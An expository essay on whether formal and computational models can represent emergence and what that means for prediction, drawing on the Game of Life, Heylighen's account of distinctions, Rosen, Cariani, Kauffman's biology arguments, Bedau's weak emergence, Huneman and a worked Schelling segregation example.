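# Can formal and computational models represent emergence, and what does the answer mean for prediction?

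## What models, simulations and emergence are

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of interacting parts, of properties or behaviour that the parts do not have on their own. Rizi, in *What is emergence, after all?*, says that emergent phenomena arise from interactions among a system's components and that nobody can readily infer them by examining the components in isolation. Temperature is a standard example: it measures the average energy of motion of many molecules, and a single molecule has no temperature. *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (2025), a preprint, gives an example with only two parts, an electric dipole, which is a pair of equal and opposite charges a small distance apart. Although their charges add up to zero, the pair turns to line up with an electric field. Neither charge could do this alone, since a single charge has no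 orientation.

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that adding up the separate actions of the parts of a living body does not give the action of the body, and George Henry Lewes gave the word "emergence" a philosophical sense in 1875. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the British tradition that followed reached its height with C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Interest then faded, but it revived with the digital computer. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2022) points out that computers gave researchers the tools to build models of emergent phenomena and study them systematically. Researchers still have no agreed definition of emergence. Brodu's *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems* finds as many definitions as there are theoretical frameworks, and John Holland, a founder of complex-systems research,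 wrote in his 1998 book on emergence that he had no concise definition to offer.

### Models and simulations

A formal model has three parts. The state space is the set of states the model allows its system to be in. The rule of change gives, for each state, the next state or, if the model includes chance, the probabilities of the possible next states. The starting state is the state in which a run begins. Philosophers of physics use nearly the same scheme. De Haro (2019), in *Towards a theory of emergence for the physical sciences*, defines an uninterpreted theory as a state space, a set of quantities and a dynamics. His definition has no starting state because one theory covers many possible starts, so anyone who wants to run the model has to supply one.

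A model of a savings account can be very small. The state is the balance, the rule is "multiply by 1.03 each year", and the starting state is a deposit of 100. In symbols, if x(t) is the state at step t and F is the rule, then x(t+1) = F(x(t)). In a simulation, a person or a computer applies the rule step by step, working out x(1) from x(0), then x(2) from x(1), and so on.

The savings account doesn't need a simulation, because the formula 100 × 1.03ⁿ gives the balance after n years directly. Many models have no known formula of this sort. Brodu notes that no one can solve some of the equations of physics this way, so engineers compute approximate answers step by step. Other simulations have no equations for the whole system. In the "boids" model of flocking, which Gershenson describes, each simulated particle avoids collisions with its neighbours, keeps to their average velocity and stays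 close to them. The programmer writes these local rules, and the particles form flocks when the program runs.

### The Game of Life

The example that writers on emergence use most often is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together in discrete steps according to the states of their neighbours. The grid is square and has no edge, each cell is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule has two clauses:

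- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive; any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive; any other dead cell stays dead.

A state of the model is a complete assignment of "live" or "dead" to the cells. A patch of ten cells by ten has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each additional cell doubles the number. The Game of Life is a fixed model, which means that its state space (the set of all possible states), though large, stays the same while the system runs, as do its variables and rule of change.

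Some starting patterns do little. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. Three live cells in a row alternate between a horizontal and a vertical line. The glider is more surprising because it moves. It has five live cells: a row of three, one directly above the right-hand end of the row, and one diagonally up and to the left of that. In the first step, two of the five die because each has only one live neighbour, and two dead cells with exactly three live neighbours come alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further right and one cell further down. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this cycle for ever.

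Abbott's *Emergence Explained* emphasises that the rule only turns individual cells on and off, and contains no procedure for producing or moving a glider. The cells themselves don't move, but an observer watching the grid sees a travelling object and can describe it without mentioning cells.

That second description is an example of coarse-graining, which is a map that groups many detailed states into one higher-level state. A glider alone on a grid passes through four shapes before it repeats. If we give all four shapes in a cycle the position of the first, four detailed states become one higher-level state, "glider at row r, column c". A macro-model is a model stated only in coarse-grained variables like these. The glider's macro-model has a single rule, which is to add one to both r and c every four steps. We can then find the glider's position after 4,000 steps by adding 1,000 to both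 r and c, instead of updating the grid 4,000 times as the detailed model requires.

The short cut works because running the cells for four steps and then reading off the glider's position gives the same result as reading off the position first and then applying the macro-rule. If C is the coarse-graining, F the detailed rule and G the macro-rule, then C(F⁴(x)) = G(C(x)), where F⁴ means four applications of F. The equation holds only while the glider is alone on the grid. When it runs into other live cells, its position no longer determines what happens next.

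Many coarse-grainings have no exact macro-rule. Counting the live cells is one example. Three live cells in a row become three live cells at the next step, but three live cells far apart all die. Both patterns start with a count of three, so no rule that uses only the count can give the correct next count for both.

### Weak emergence, strong emergence and emergence relative to a model

The philosopher Mark Bedau defines weak emergence as system-level behaviour that the parts and their rules fix completely, but that nobody can derive from them except by simulation. The R-pentomino, another pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, is a good candidate. It settles only after 1,103 steps, by which time it has grown to 116 live cells and sent out six gliders. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) observes more generally that, for some starting patterns, the only apparent way to learn the state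 after 1,000 steps is to go through the 999 steps in between.

Strong emergence concerns system-level facts that no one could deduce from the parts even in principle. Broad gave the classic criterion in 1925, in a passage that De Haro quotes in full. The characteristic properties of a whole made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R are emergent if no one could deduce them from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C, in isolation or in wholes of any other form. It is hard for a property to qualify as emergent on this test, because knowledge of the parts in other combinations counts. A chemist who has never seen a given compound, for example, may use everything that its elements do in all other compounds. Broad conceded that he could not give a conclusive example. Gershenson uses "strong emergence" for a different idea, downward causation, in which the whole has causal influence on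 its own parts. The two ideas often appear together in the literature, but non-deducibility is the one that bears on what a model can contain.

Emergence relative to a model occurs when a system departs from what an observer's model of it allows, so that the observer needs a new model. For example, an observer who tracks a lone glider in Conway's Game of Life by row and column has a model with no state for "no glider". If the glider hits a cluster of live cells and breaks up, the system has departed from that model, although every cell has still followed Conway's rule. Abbott uses the similar phrase "emergent over a model" for something else, a phenomenon that people can understand in its own terms and that elements of the model implement. In his sense, a glider is emergent over the Game of Life even when the glider behaves as expected.

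### Four things called prediction

People who disagree about whether emergent behaviour is predictable often have different kinds of prediction in mind. The most demanding kind specifies the exact future state, such as which cells in the Game of Life will be live at step 1,000. A less demanding kind gives only a coarse-grained quantity, such as the number of live cells at that step or the position of a glider. A forecaster can sometimes predict such a quantity correctly without knowing the system's detailed state at that step.

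One can also try to predict the kind of behaviour that will occur, such as whether a pattern will die out, settle into a repeating cycle, or grow for ever. This kind of forecast specifies no particular state and often no date. Finally, one can estimate a probability, for example by filling a patch of the grid at random ten thousand times and recording how often a glider appears within the first 1,000 steps. This frequency can be an accurate forecast for the next random patch and still leave open what that patch will do.

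Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. An exact state yields every coarse-grained quantity at the same moment, since anyone who knows which cells are live can count them. But exact states may not reveal the kind of behaviour. *Self-Organization, Emergence and the Architecture of Complexity* (Francis Heylighen, 1989) gives the example of a systematic search for the solution to a problem. Because the search follows a given rule, one can predict which state it will examine at step N, but not whether that state will be a solution. A thief who tries the combinations of a four-digit lock in order from 0000 knows that the five-hundredth attempt will be 0499, but not whether it will open the lock.

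Questions with no time limit are also difficult to answer by simulation. A simulation of the Game of Life gives the exact state at every step it runs, but even after a million steps of steady growth, we can't tell from the simulation alone whether the growth will ever stop.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

The general form of that difficulty comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. It has an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For each combination of the machine's current condition and the symbol under the head, the table specifies either what to write, which way to move and what condition to enter next, or that the machine should halt. Mathematicians generally accept that a Turing machine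 can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following exact instructions.

A universal machine is a Turing machine that can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. If its tape contains a description of another machine and that machine's input, it produces the result the other machine would. An ordinary computer does the same when it runs a program, except that its memory is limited.

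The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. A class of yes-or-no questions is called undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly, and Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable. The term applies to the class as a whole, and the answer for many individual programs is still easy to find.

*Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) reports the proof that the Game of Life is also Turing-universal, which means that it can compute anything that a computer with unlimited memory and time can. The primer *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) sketches the construction, in which gliders carry information over any distance and suitable groups of live cells act as logic gates when gliders strike them. The programmer chooses the starting state and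 leaves Conway's rule unchanged.

### Representing a behaviour and predicting it

In the abstract of *Modelling Emergence* (1991), which he reprints in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, Heylighen defines emergence as a process that no fixed model can describe. He concludes that traditional formal and computational models cannot represent its more general types. He argues that emergence requires a metamodel, which describes how one model of a system is replaced by another with different variables or states. He thought that researchers could generalise the traditional models to provide one.

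Representing a behaviour is different from predicting it. A model represents a behaviour if some run of the model, from some starting state, contains a counterpart of that behaviour. A person predicts a behaviour by reaching a true and well-founded statement about it before it happens. For example, an insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die next year to within a few per cent, using a table of ages and death rates that contains no counterpart of any illness or accident.

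Conversely, a model can represent behaviour that its own inventor fails to predict, as happened in the first year of the Game of Life. Conway conjectured that no pattern with finitely many live cells could keep growing for ever, and he offered fifty dollars to the first person to prove or disprove this by the end of 1970. In November a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Bill Gosper won the prize with the glider gun, a group of cells that stays in place and produces a new glider every 30 steps. The gun had been in the model's state space since Conway settled on the rule, and the rule fixed everything it would do.

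## The view that no fixed model can represent emergence

The glider gun surprised Conway, but it was in the Game of Life's state space before anyone found it. Heylighen's argument is about changes that a fixed model does not contain, however long it runs. The abstract of *Modelling Emergence* gives his conclusion, and *Distinction Dynamics*, a paper from about the same time, gives his reasoning.

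### Models as systems of distinctions

Heylighen's unit of description is the distinction, which separates a class of things or states from everything outside it. He breaks a model down into several types of distinction. An object is a distinction between the thing of interest and its background. A property, such as being red, separates the things that have it from those that lack it. A state combines objects and properties, such as one ball moving left in one place and another at rest elsewhere. Time separates past, present and future, and a law of motion separates the changes of state that can happen from those that cannot.

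All these distinctions last in what Heylighen calls a classical model. His typical examples are planets and billiard balls. Balls do not merge, vanish or break in two, and all observers agree on which properties each ball has. Two different states never lead to the same later state, so two histories that differ at one moment differ at every other moment. Only the combination changes, as when a ball moves. Heylighen describes the state space as closed because no movement inside the model can produce a state outside that space.

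Adding randomness to a model does not add new possibilities to it. A model of a die has to list six outcomes before it can give each a probability of one sixth, and no number of throws will produce a seven. Heylighen therefore counts purely random change as closed too, since a probability only has meaning over a fixed set of possibilities.

On his account, emergence changes the distinctions themselves. A new object appears, or two things stop being separate, and the set of possible states grows or shrinks. One model describes the system before the change and another describes it afterwards. The change from the first model to the second needs its own description, which is the metamodel.

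This conclusion follows almost automatically from Heylighen's definition of emergence. Whether any real process fits the definition remains an open question. No single model could represent such a process, even if the model had been made as broad as possible beforehand.

### Four things that can happen to distinctions

Heylighen sorts processes by what they do to distinctions, and derives from this whether an observer can predict the future and recover the past.

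| Process | Earlier states to later states | Future | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinctions conserved | One to one | Predictable | Recoverable |
| Distinctions destroyed | Many to one | Predictable | Not recoverable |
| Distinctions created | One to many | Unpredictable | Recoverable |
| Distinctions created and destroyed | Many to many | Unpredictable | Not recoverable |

The savings account conserves distinctions, since anyone who knows this year's balance can work out both next year's and last year's. The Game of Life destroys them, because an empty grid and a grid with one live cell both lead to an empty grid. Someone who sees an empty grid therefore knows what comes next but not what came before. A written record of coin tosses creates distinctions, because HTH may become HTHH or HTHT, but each of those can only have come from HTH. A random walk both creates and destroys them,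 because a walker at position 5 may step to 4 or 6 and may have come from either.

*The Principle of Causality*, a web page that draws on Heylighen's work, associates the classical world view with the assumption that the top row always holds. Quantum mechanics and the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium drop that assumption.

The word "created" is ambiguous, as the coin and the walker show. Both are unpredictable, but we can write down their state spaces in advance. The coin's contains all finite strings of H and T, and the walker's contains all whole numbers. Both are therefore closed, by Heylighen's own remark about chance. If a process creates distinctions only between states that the model already lists, we can't predict it, but we don't have to change the model. His conclusion requires new objects or new properties, which change the list. He allows for this difference when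 he says that a process may conserve distinctions of one type while destroying or creating those of another. But a reader who saw only the table could wrongly conclude that an unpredictable process must have a changing state space.

### Two magnets and a broken glass

Heylighen's main example does involve a change in the list of variables. A rigid body in space has six degrees of freedom, or numbers that can vary independently, three for its position and three for its orientation. (A full state would also include speeds, but he counts only these.) Two separate magnets therefore need twelve numbers. If they come close enough, they snap together and move as one rigid body, which needs only six.

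We can choose the twelve numbers so that the loss of degrees of freedom is easy to see. Let q be the six numbers that give the position and orientation of magnet A, and let r be the six that give the position and orientation of magnet B relative to A. While the magnets are apart, both q and r vary. Once they stick, r keeps a constant value r₀ and only q varies, which leaves 12 − 6 = 6 degrees of freedom. We can still work out magnet B's position from q and r₀.

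Breaking a glass increases how many numbers are needed to describe it, whereas joining the magnets reduced how many they needed. The whole glass needs six numbers, two pieces need twelve, and n rigid pieces need 6n. This case is harder for the old model than the magnets are. In the magnet example, r still has a value after the change, though a constant one. The model of the whole glass has no r because there is no second piece for it to describe.

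According to Heylighen, no classical model can represent either event. He describes the collision by following one magnet, A. It moves along the path set by its own law of motion until it touches B, and then a stronger constraint that was not part of A's model takes over.

### Variation, selection and closure

Heylighen explains where new distinctions come from by generalising natural selection. Variation produces different configurations, and selection removes the unstable ones. He grants that "stable configurations survive" is a tautology (true by definition), but argues that, like the laws of logic, it is useful for rewriting and simplifying a description.

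Heylighen uses closure to explain why some configurations are stable. In mathematics, a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member, as adding two whole numbers always gives a whole number. Heylighen extends the term to assemblies of parts. An assembly is closed if the processes among its parts keep reproducing the feature that sets it apart from its surroundings. An animal, for example, remains a distinguishable whole as new cells replace those that die. In the 1989 paper with the search example, Heylighen identifies the emergent property with the new distinction that closure creates. This distinction replaces the more elementary ones between the parts, and the closed assembly can then serve as a part of something larger.

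Both variation and selection can be internal or external. A mutation is internal variation because it changes a gene inside a chromosome. Sexual reproduction combines chromosomes from two organisms, so it is external to each organism but internal to the species. Selection is internal when an embryo fails because its own organisation is unstable, and external when the environment eliminates an organism. Heylighen concedes that these labels depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Carbon dioxide in the air is an external condition for someone who studies only plants, but a product of the system for someone who studies plants and animals together. He adds that any external selection becomes internal in a large enough system. An observer who includes both magnets from the beginning will therefore not regard their collision as an intrusion.

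*Modelling Emergence* classifies emergence by four criteria, which Heylighen lists in the abstract:

- the amount of variety, meaning how many distinct configurations there are;
- whether variation and selection are internal or external;
- the number of levels, which is two for molecules that join directly into a crystal and more for a body made of organs made of cells;
- the contingency of the constraint, which presumably means whether the outcome could have been different.

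He claims that traditional formal and computational models fail for "the more general types" in this classification, but he does not say that they fail for every type.

### Attractors and the loss of distinctions

Heylighen himself makes a partial concession when he discusses complex dynamics, his name for the mathematics of chaos and related subjects. Its central concept is the attractor, a region of state space that a system can enter but cannot leave. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging still wherever it starts. Many starting states lead to one final state, so the distinctions between them disappear. Classical mechanics does not allow this. Under Liouville's theorem, the volume of a region of states stays the same as the states evolve, whereas an attractor is generally smaller than the region of states that lead to it.

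The magnets fit this description. In the model with twelve numbers, the states with r = r₀ form a six-dimensional region, and the system enters it when the magnets snap together. The other states remain in the state space, but the system can no longer reach them. Heylighen accepts this analysis. A fixed model can therefore represent the magnets sticking together, as long as it is not a classical model that conserves every distinction.

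Some systems appear to create distinctions. As a parameter changes, one attractor may split into two, and the border between the starting states that lead to each can be so intricate that no measurement can determine which side a given state is on. Two runs that look identical at the start then finish far apart. Heylighen does not count this as real creation, because the starting states were different all along and the instruments failed to separate them. He maintains that complex dynamics cannot represent a true expansion of the state space, such as an object breaking in two. After this concession, his argument depends on the example of the glass and no longer on that of the magnets.

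He calls for a completely new theory to account for expansion, but *Distinction Dynamics* explicitly leaves out the theory's mathematics. In the 1989 paper he argues that a few simple closure operations, applied repeatedly, generate all the fundamental types of order found in emerging systems, but he admits that he cannot yet prove this formally. He supplies no equation or algorithm that takes one model and returns the next, so in this form a metamodel can describe how one model gave way to another after the event, but it cannot forecast which variables the new model will need.

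Heylighen sketches a computer program, in place of the mathematics, to help people with ill-defined problems. It would consist of "if ... then ..." modules that exchange messages, and it would vary and recombine these modules and keep groups that form closed wholes. The most similar existing system he names is the classifier system, a type of learning program that evolves such rules, but he finds no explicit mechanism for emergence in it because the information in each module is fixed. In his own design, a human user provides the first modules, can add others at any time and judges the proposed solutions. Heylighen assigns this user the role of the external environment, so at least some of the new distinctions would come from a person.

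### Heylighen's later account

Heylighen also wrote *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural*, the December 2025 preprint that discusses the electric dipole and has since appeared in the journal *Complexities*. It explains emergence by coupling and constraint, without a metamodel.

Heylighen defines a property as a relation between an input to a system and the output that follows. For example, we find an object's colour by shining white light on it and seeing what comes back. If the object reflects yellow light and we place blue glass in the path of that light, the light that gets through looks greenish. The object's output has become the glass's input, which Heylighen calls coupling, and "green" is a property of the coupled pair that neither part has alone. Coupling also constrains the parts. A grain of sand, for instance, can no longer move independently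 once it is part of a piece of sandstone. Heylighen treats such constraints as laws that hold inside the whole, and calls their effect on the parts downward causation.

New wholes form when parts interact at random until they reach a stable arrangement. *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* defines the state space for this process by the degrees of freedom of the separate parts, so the space exists before the parts couple. The system then self-organises by entering an attractor. The two magnets are an example of this, and Heylighen had already agreed that a model with a fixed state space can represent them.

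The later paper's argument for novelty is mostly about prediction. Heylighen argues that nobody can predict which arrangement will form, even in principle, because quantum events are uncertain and some systems amplify tiny differences. He adds that the number of possible combinations is "effectively infinite". One of his examples is a piece of iron whose atoms act as tiny magnets that at first point in random directions. A few neighbours line up by chance, and others join them until the whole piece points in one direction, which no one can predict. But a model that assigns each atom a direction already includes every possible result, so a fixed model can represent an outcome that its user cannot predict. A huge number of combinations doesn't make a state space impossible to specify either, since one sentence can define the Game of Life's vast state space. The later paper therefore gives reasons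 to doubt prediction but adds little to the 1991 claim about representation.

### Models that stop working

In *Relational Closure* (1990), Heylighen has the observer build a model from the distinctions that matter for a problem and ignore the rest. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen give an example in which this choice determines whether order increases or decreases. A system has four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. Their probabilities are at first 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and later 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so a fall in entropy means more order. Over the four detailed states, entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits, so order decreases. For an observer who groups the two a's together and the two b's together, entropy falls from 1 to 0.97 bits, so order increases. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that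 "there is no magic" in emergence if it is a process that requires a change of model for better understanding and prediction, since the system itself is the same under every description.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave a more formal account of how models relate to the systems they describe. In his modelling relation, causes change the state of a natural system, while rules of inference lead from one statement to another in a formal system. The modeller measures the natural system, encodes the result in symbols, applies the rules and decodes the answer as a prediction. The formal system is a model of the natural one if its inferences match the natural changes. If N is the natural change, E the encoding and F the inference, the condition is E(N(s)) = F(E(s)) for each state s. The macro-model of the glider had to meet a condition of the same form.

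A model includes a few measured quantities of a system and leaves out the rest. Its equations can hold for years while the omitted quantities make no difference, then fail when those quantities begin to matter. Rosen, who also argued that organisms are not computable, understood emergence as a system departing from its model in this way.

Bich and Bocchi (2012), in *Emergent Processes as Generation of Discontinuities*, draw on Rosen to explain why living things so often behave in ways their models don't cover. A model of change has rules of interaction, boundary conditions (the circumstances it takes as given) and parameters. When an object slides down a slope, its motion changes none of these. But a living cell's metabolism maintains the internal environment in which it takes place. It also produces new kinds of components, which interact in new ways and can alter that environment further.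 Bich and Bocchi conclude that each such reorganisation requires a new model, and that natural evolution is a succession of emergences, each with its own description, rather than one continuous dynamics. They present this as a thesis about how observers can describe nature, and leave metaphysics aside.

Peter Cariani, who developed the idea of emergence relative to a model, turned it into a test. In Brodu's summary, Cariani starts from an observer's basic functions, which are measurement, computation and control, and asks how new ones arise. Cariani (2009), in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, distinguishes combinatoric novelty, or new combinations of existing basic elements, from creative novelty, which adds new basic elements. A summary in *Emergence and explanation* (1997), an issue of the journal *Intellectica*, describes the difference by counting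 each independent observable, or measured quantity, as one dimension of the observer's model. To keep predicting a system, the observer must add observables, and therefore dimensions, if the system creates new basic elements, but not if it only recombines existing ones.

Suppose a biologist uses two measurements, light and noise, to predict when an animal will flee. If the animal learns to flee from noise only in the dark, the biologist needs a new rule for the same two quantities. If the animal starts to respond to a smell, it will sometimes flee and sometimes stay under the same light and noise. No rule that uses only those two quantities will fit, so the biologist has to measure a third.

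By this test, Heylighen's glass is a case of creative emergence and his magnets are not, because an observer of the glass has to add six numbers, while an observer of the magnets can drop six. In the Game of Life, the result depends on what the observer tracks. Someone who tracks every cell never needs another variable, so for that observer everything that happens on the grid is combinatoric. Someone who tracks only a glider's position needs new variables once the glider breaks up.

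An observer can carry out Cariani's test, but it does not establish that the system itself has changed. *Detection and emergence* (2011) draws a similar contrast between "syntactic" emergence, which requires new computations, and "semantic" emergence, which requires new observables. Among its examples of a missing observable is the presence of another celestial body. In the 1840s, astronomers had to add Neptune to their model to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path, although Neptune had been there all along. Heylighen's broken glass, by contrast, does have more pieces than before, but an observer whose model has just failed may not know whether the system has changed or the model was missing something already there.

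### Uses that nobody can list in advance

The most ambitious of these arguments comes from biology. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) claim in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that no law determines the course of evolution, because nobody can state its phase space beforehand. They use "phase space" to mean whatever space of possibilities a theory needs, or its state space.

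Physicists choose a phase space before they calculate anything. Newton's mechanics works with positions and momenta, and the theory of gases with pressure, volume and temperature. This holds for chaotic systems too. Longo and colleagues point out that prediction already fails with two planets around a sun, although the phase space is well defined and the equations fully determine the planets' paths. They argue that the unpredictability of biological evolution lies instead in the phase space itself.

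The variables that matter in evolution, they argue, are the ones that natural selection acts on, and selection acts on whole organisms. A part has a function if it helps to sustain the whole. The heart's function is to pump blood, while the sound it makes is a side effect. But side effects can become functions when circumstances change, as can features that evolved for some other purpose. From here the argument runs as follows:

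1. The possible uses of any part of an organism are indefinite in number, and there is no way to put them in order.
2. No algorithm can therefore list them.
3. Selection may turn any of these uses into a function, and the function then becomes a variable that a theory of evolution has to include.
4. Nobody can therefore name all the variables in advance, and without them nobody can write the equations of motion.
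5. Nobody can name the future niches in advance either. Niches supply the boundary conditions, so even someone who had the equations could not solve them.

Longo and colleagues speak of "enablement" rather than causes fixed by law. A new organism makes new niches possible without determining what will live in them. Their claim is about how hearts came to exist and what will come after them, and they do not deny that physics can in principle explain how an existing heart works.

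Longo and colleagues also observe that most complex things will never exist. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are 20²⁰⁰ (about 10²⁶⁰) possible proteins 200 amino acids long, and the universe has had time to make only a minute fraction of them. History therefore matters in biology, because what exists now depends on which possibilities came up earlier. But this does not by itself make the phase space change, since a very short program could list all these proteins given enough time. Longo and colleagues accept the general point for ordinary glass, which has a stable phase space even though it never explores all its possible arrangements. Their argument therefore depends more on uses than on the size of the numbers.

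The screwdriver is the standard example of an object whose uses nobody can list in full. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) applies the argument to screwdrivers and then to a "molecular screwdriver" in a cell, where any use that helps the cell survive may become a function. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) suggests tying the screwdriver to a stick to spear fish, and renting it out for five per cent of the catch. Kauffman has also told a story, said to be true, about the invention of the tractor. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis the engineers put it on, until one engineer noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. The block had always been rigid, but its use as a chassis was new and would not have appeared on a list of the functions of engine parts.

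Andrea Roli and Kauffman restated the claim in terms of set theory in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021). A state space is a set, and they argue that set theory does not apply to affordances, the opportunities for action that a thing offers an organism. If they are right, no one can use a mathematical theory built on sets to deduce how the biosphere will evolve.

Kauffman calls the set of next steps open to a system from its current state the "adjacent possible". According to *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024), when a truly adaptive system takes one of these steps, its state space and laws of motion also evolve. If so, an observer could find out what lies two steps away only after the system had taken the first step.

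If the argument about uses is sound, it is stronger than any appeal to chaos or chance, because it implies that there is no state space in which to represent the future. The argument depends on its first step, the claim that uses are indefinite and impossible to order. Longo and colleagues introduce this claim with the words "in our views", though they speak in one place of a "provable impossibility". The argument also depends on what it means to list a use, since a program could print every possible English sentence, including a description of every future use, without being able to tell which sentences describe real uses.

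They also have to explain why describing the molecules would not be enough, since physicists can state the phase space of molecules. They answer that a mutation may be a quantum event in that space, but the new function it leads to belongs to the space of organisms and their traits, where selection acts, and is not one of the variables of quantum mechanics. As with Heylighen's glass, the claim that the state space grows is about variables at a chosen level of description.

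*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, a commentary on the work of the psychologist Liane Gabora, discusses a program of hers that models how artefacts evolve. Earlier programs of this type described each artefact by a finite string of symbols. Gabora's lets the user propose new attributes and weight them according to a goal or point of view. The commentary defends this feature against the suspicion that it lets the modeller rig the result, arguing that no one could have included all the relevant attributes at the start. As in the program that Heylighen sketched, the user supplies the new variables.

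## The view that simulation represents emergence

Mark Bedau holds that an ordinary program that repeatedly applies one unchanging rule already contains emergent behaviour. His examples don't require a user to supply new variables.

### Bedau's definition

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of parts. Its microstates are the states of the parts, and its macrostates are properties that consist entirely of microstates, such as the number of live cells in the Game of Life. A rule called the microdynamic governs how the microstates change. Bedau calls a macrostate weakly emergent exactly when one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation".

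The external conditions are whatever comes from outside the system and its rule. A closed system without chance has only one, its starting state. Each arrival of a part from outside adds another, as does each chance outcome if the rule includes chance. We would therefore need both the rules and the list of dice throws to derive how a game of snakes and ladders ends. Bedau also allows the number and identity of the parts to change over time, so his definition covers programs in which agents are born and die.

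The phrase "only by simulation" excludes anything a formula gives directly, such as the savings balance after n years or the position of a lone glider. As far as anyone knows, simulation is the only way to show that the R-pentomino stops growing.

Bedau means this as a fact about derivations. A derivation of P must exist, and every such derivation must be a simulation. It makes no difference whether anyone has found one or was surprised by the result, just as a large number can be prime even if nobody has checked. A being with unlimited calculating speed would finish sooner than we do, but would still have to go through the steps.

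His more lifelike example is Norman Packard's model of evolution. Agents move about a grid looking for resources, and those that find enough survive and reproduce. Their genes, which can mutate, determine how they respond to what they sense. Bedau and his colleague Seymour gave each agent an extra gene that set its own mutation rate. Earlier runs with fixed rates had shown that populations did best just below a critical band of rates, from about one mutation in 1,000 to one in 100. Below the band the gene pool tends to stop changing, and above it new random strategies keep replacing good ones.

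No rule in the program makes the mutation rates approach this band. But between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of a typical run, the rates fell until they clustered there, and the population became better at gathering resources. When natural selection had no effect on the mutation genes, the rates drifted with no consistent direction. In another run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the population recovered.

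This is a strong case of a simulation representing emergence. The run contains a counterpart of a population adjusting its own capacity to evolve, though the programmer wrote rules only for individual agents and their surroundings. Heylighen's broken glass need not be an obstacle, because a programmer can model the glass as many small particles joined by bonds that snap under stress. The pieces then have positions before the glass breaks, and the bonds only stop them from moving separately.

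Bedau accepts that weakly emergent macrostates are predictable in principle, which sets his account apart from Broad's. But some philosophers would refuse to call it prediction if the only way to find out how the R-pentomino grows is to watch it. A simulation of a physical system can give a real forecast if it runs faster than the system itself, as when a computer works out tomorrow's weather in an hour. This also requires someone to have measured the external conditions well enough.

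### Huneman's version

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological*, restates Bedau's idea as computational incompressibility. A process is emergent if no procedure reaches its later states faster than running it step by step. He applies the word "emergent" primarily to processes and only secondarily to the patterns they produce. For example, a row of alternating black and white cells that all change colour at every step has a pattern that no single cell has, but we can find its state at step 1,001 just by noting that 1,001 is odd. The same blinking pattern can appear at the end of a simulation in which agents imitate one another until local norms form. Huneman does not count the first process as emergent, but he counts the second if there is no short cut to its result.

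Huneman supports the claim that some processes have no shortcut with a 1992 theorem by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. It concerns a collection of simple machines, each in one of a few states. At every step all the machines receive the same signal, 0 or 1, which depends on how many of them are in each state. How hard it is to predict the machines' states depends on the rule for this signal, not on the forecaster's skill. Some rules treat all the states alike, such as "send 0 if every state contains equally many machines, and otherwise 1". For these rules, an algorithm can predict the state at step T in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Other rules single out a particular state. For these, Huneman reports, prediction is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve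 with a polynomial amount of memory.

Behaviour at the higher level can still be predictable. In *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, Huneman (2012) distinguishes the unpredictability that emergence entails, which is compatible with determinism, from the predictions people can still make at the emergent level. Researchers who study complex systems often run a simulation many times with different parameter values, compare the results and forecast the kind of behaviour that will occur.

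### Schelling's model on a small board

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1969 model of segregation clearly illustrates this difference. Each agent has one of two colours and moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Clusters of a single colour form, although no agent has a rule to join one. Huneman points out that a cluster can outlast its members as some agents die and others arrive.

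A board of sixteen cells, small enough to work through by hand, has six black agents (B), six white agents (W) and four empty cells. An agent's neighbours are the agents in the adjoining cells, including diagonals, and an agent is content if at least half of them share its colour. We check the cells from left to right and from top to bottom. When we reach a discontented agent, we move it to the first empty cell, in the same order, where it would be content. If there is no such cell, it stays put.

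```
Start            After seven moves

B  W  .  B       W  W  B  B
W  B  W  .       W  W  B  B
.  W  B  W       W  W  B  .
B  .  W  B       .  .  .  B
```

At the start, on average, 36 per cent of an agent's neighbours share its colour. The six white agents are content, but the six black agents are not. The black agent in the top left corner, for example, has one black neighbour and two white ones. It moves to the gap in the top row, where it has two of each. Each move changes the mix of neighbours for other agents. The white agent in the third cell of the second row is content at first because three of its six neighbours are white. After two black agents have moved, only three of its seven neighbours are white, so it moves too. After seven moves, every agent is content and, on average, 80 per cent of an agent's neighbours share its colour, although no agent needs more than half to be content.

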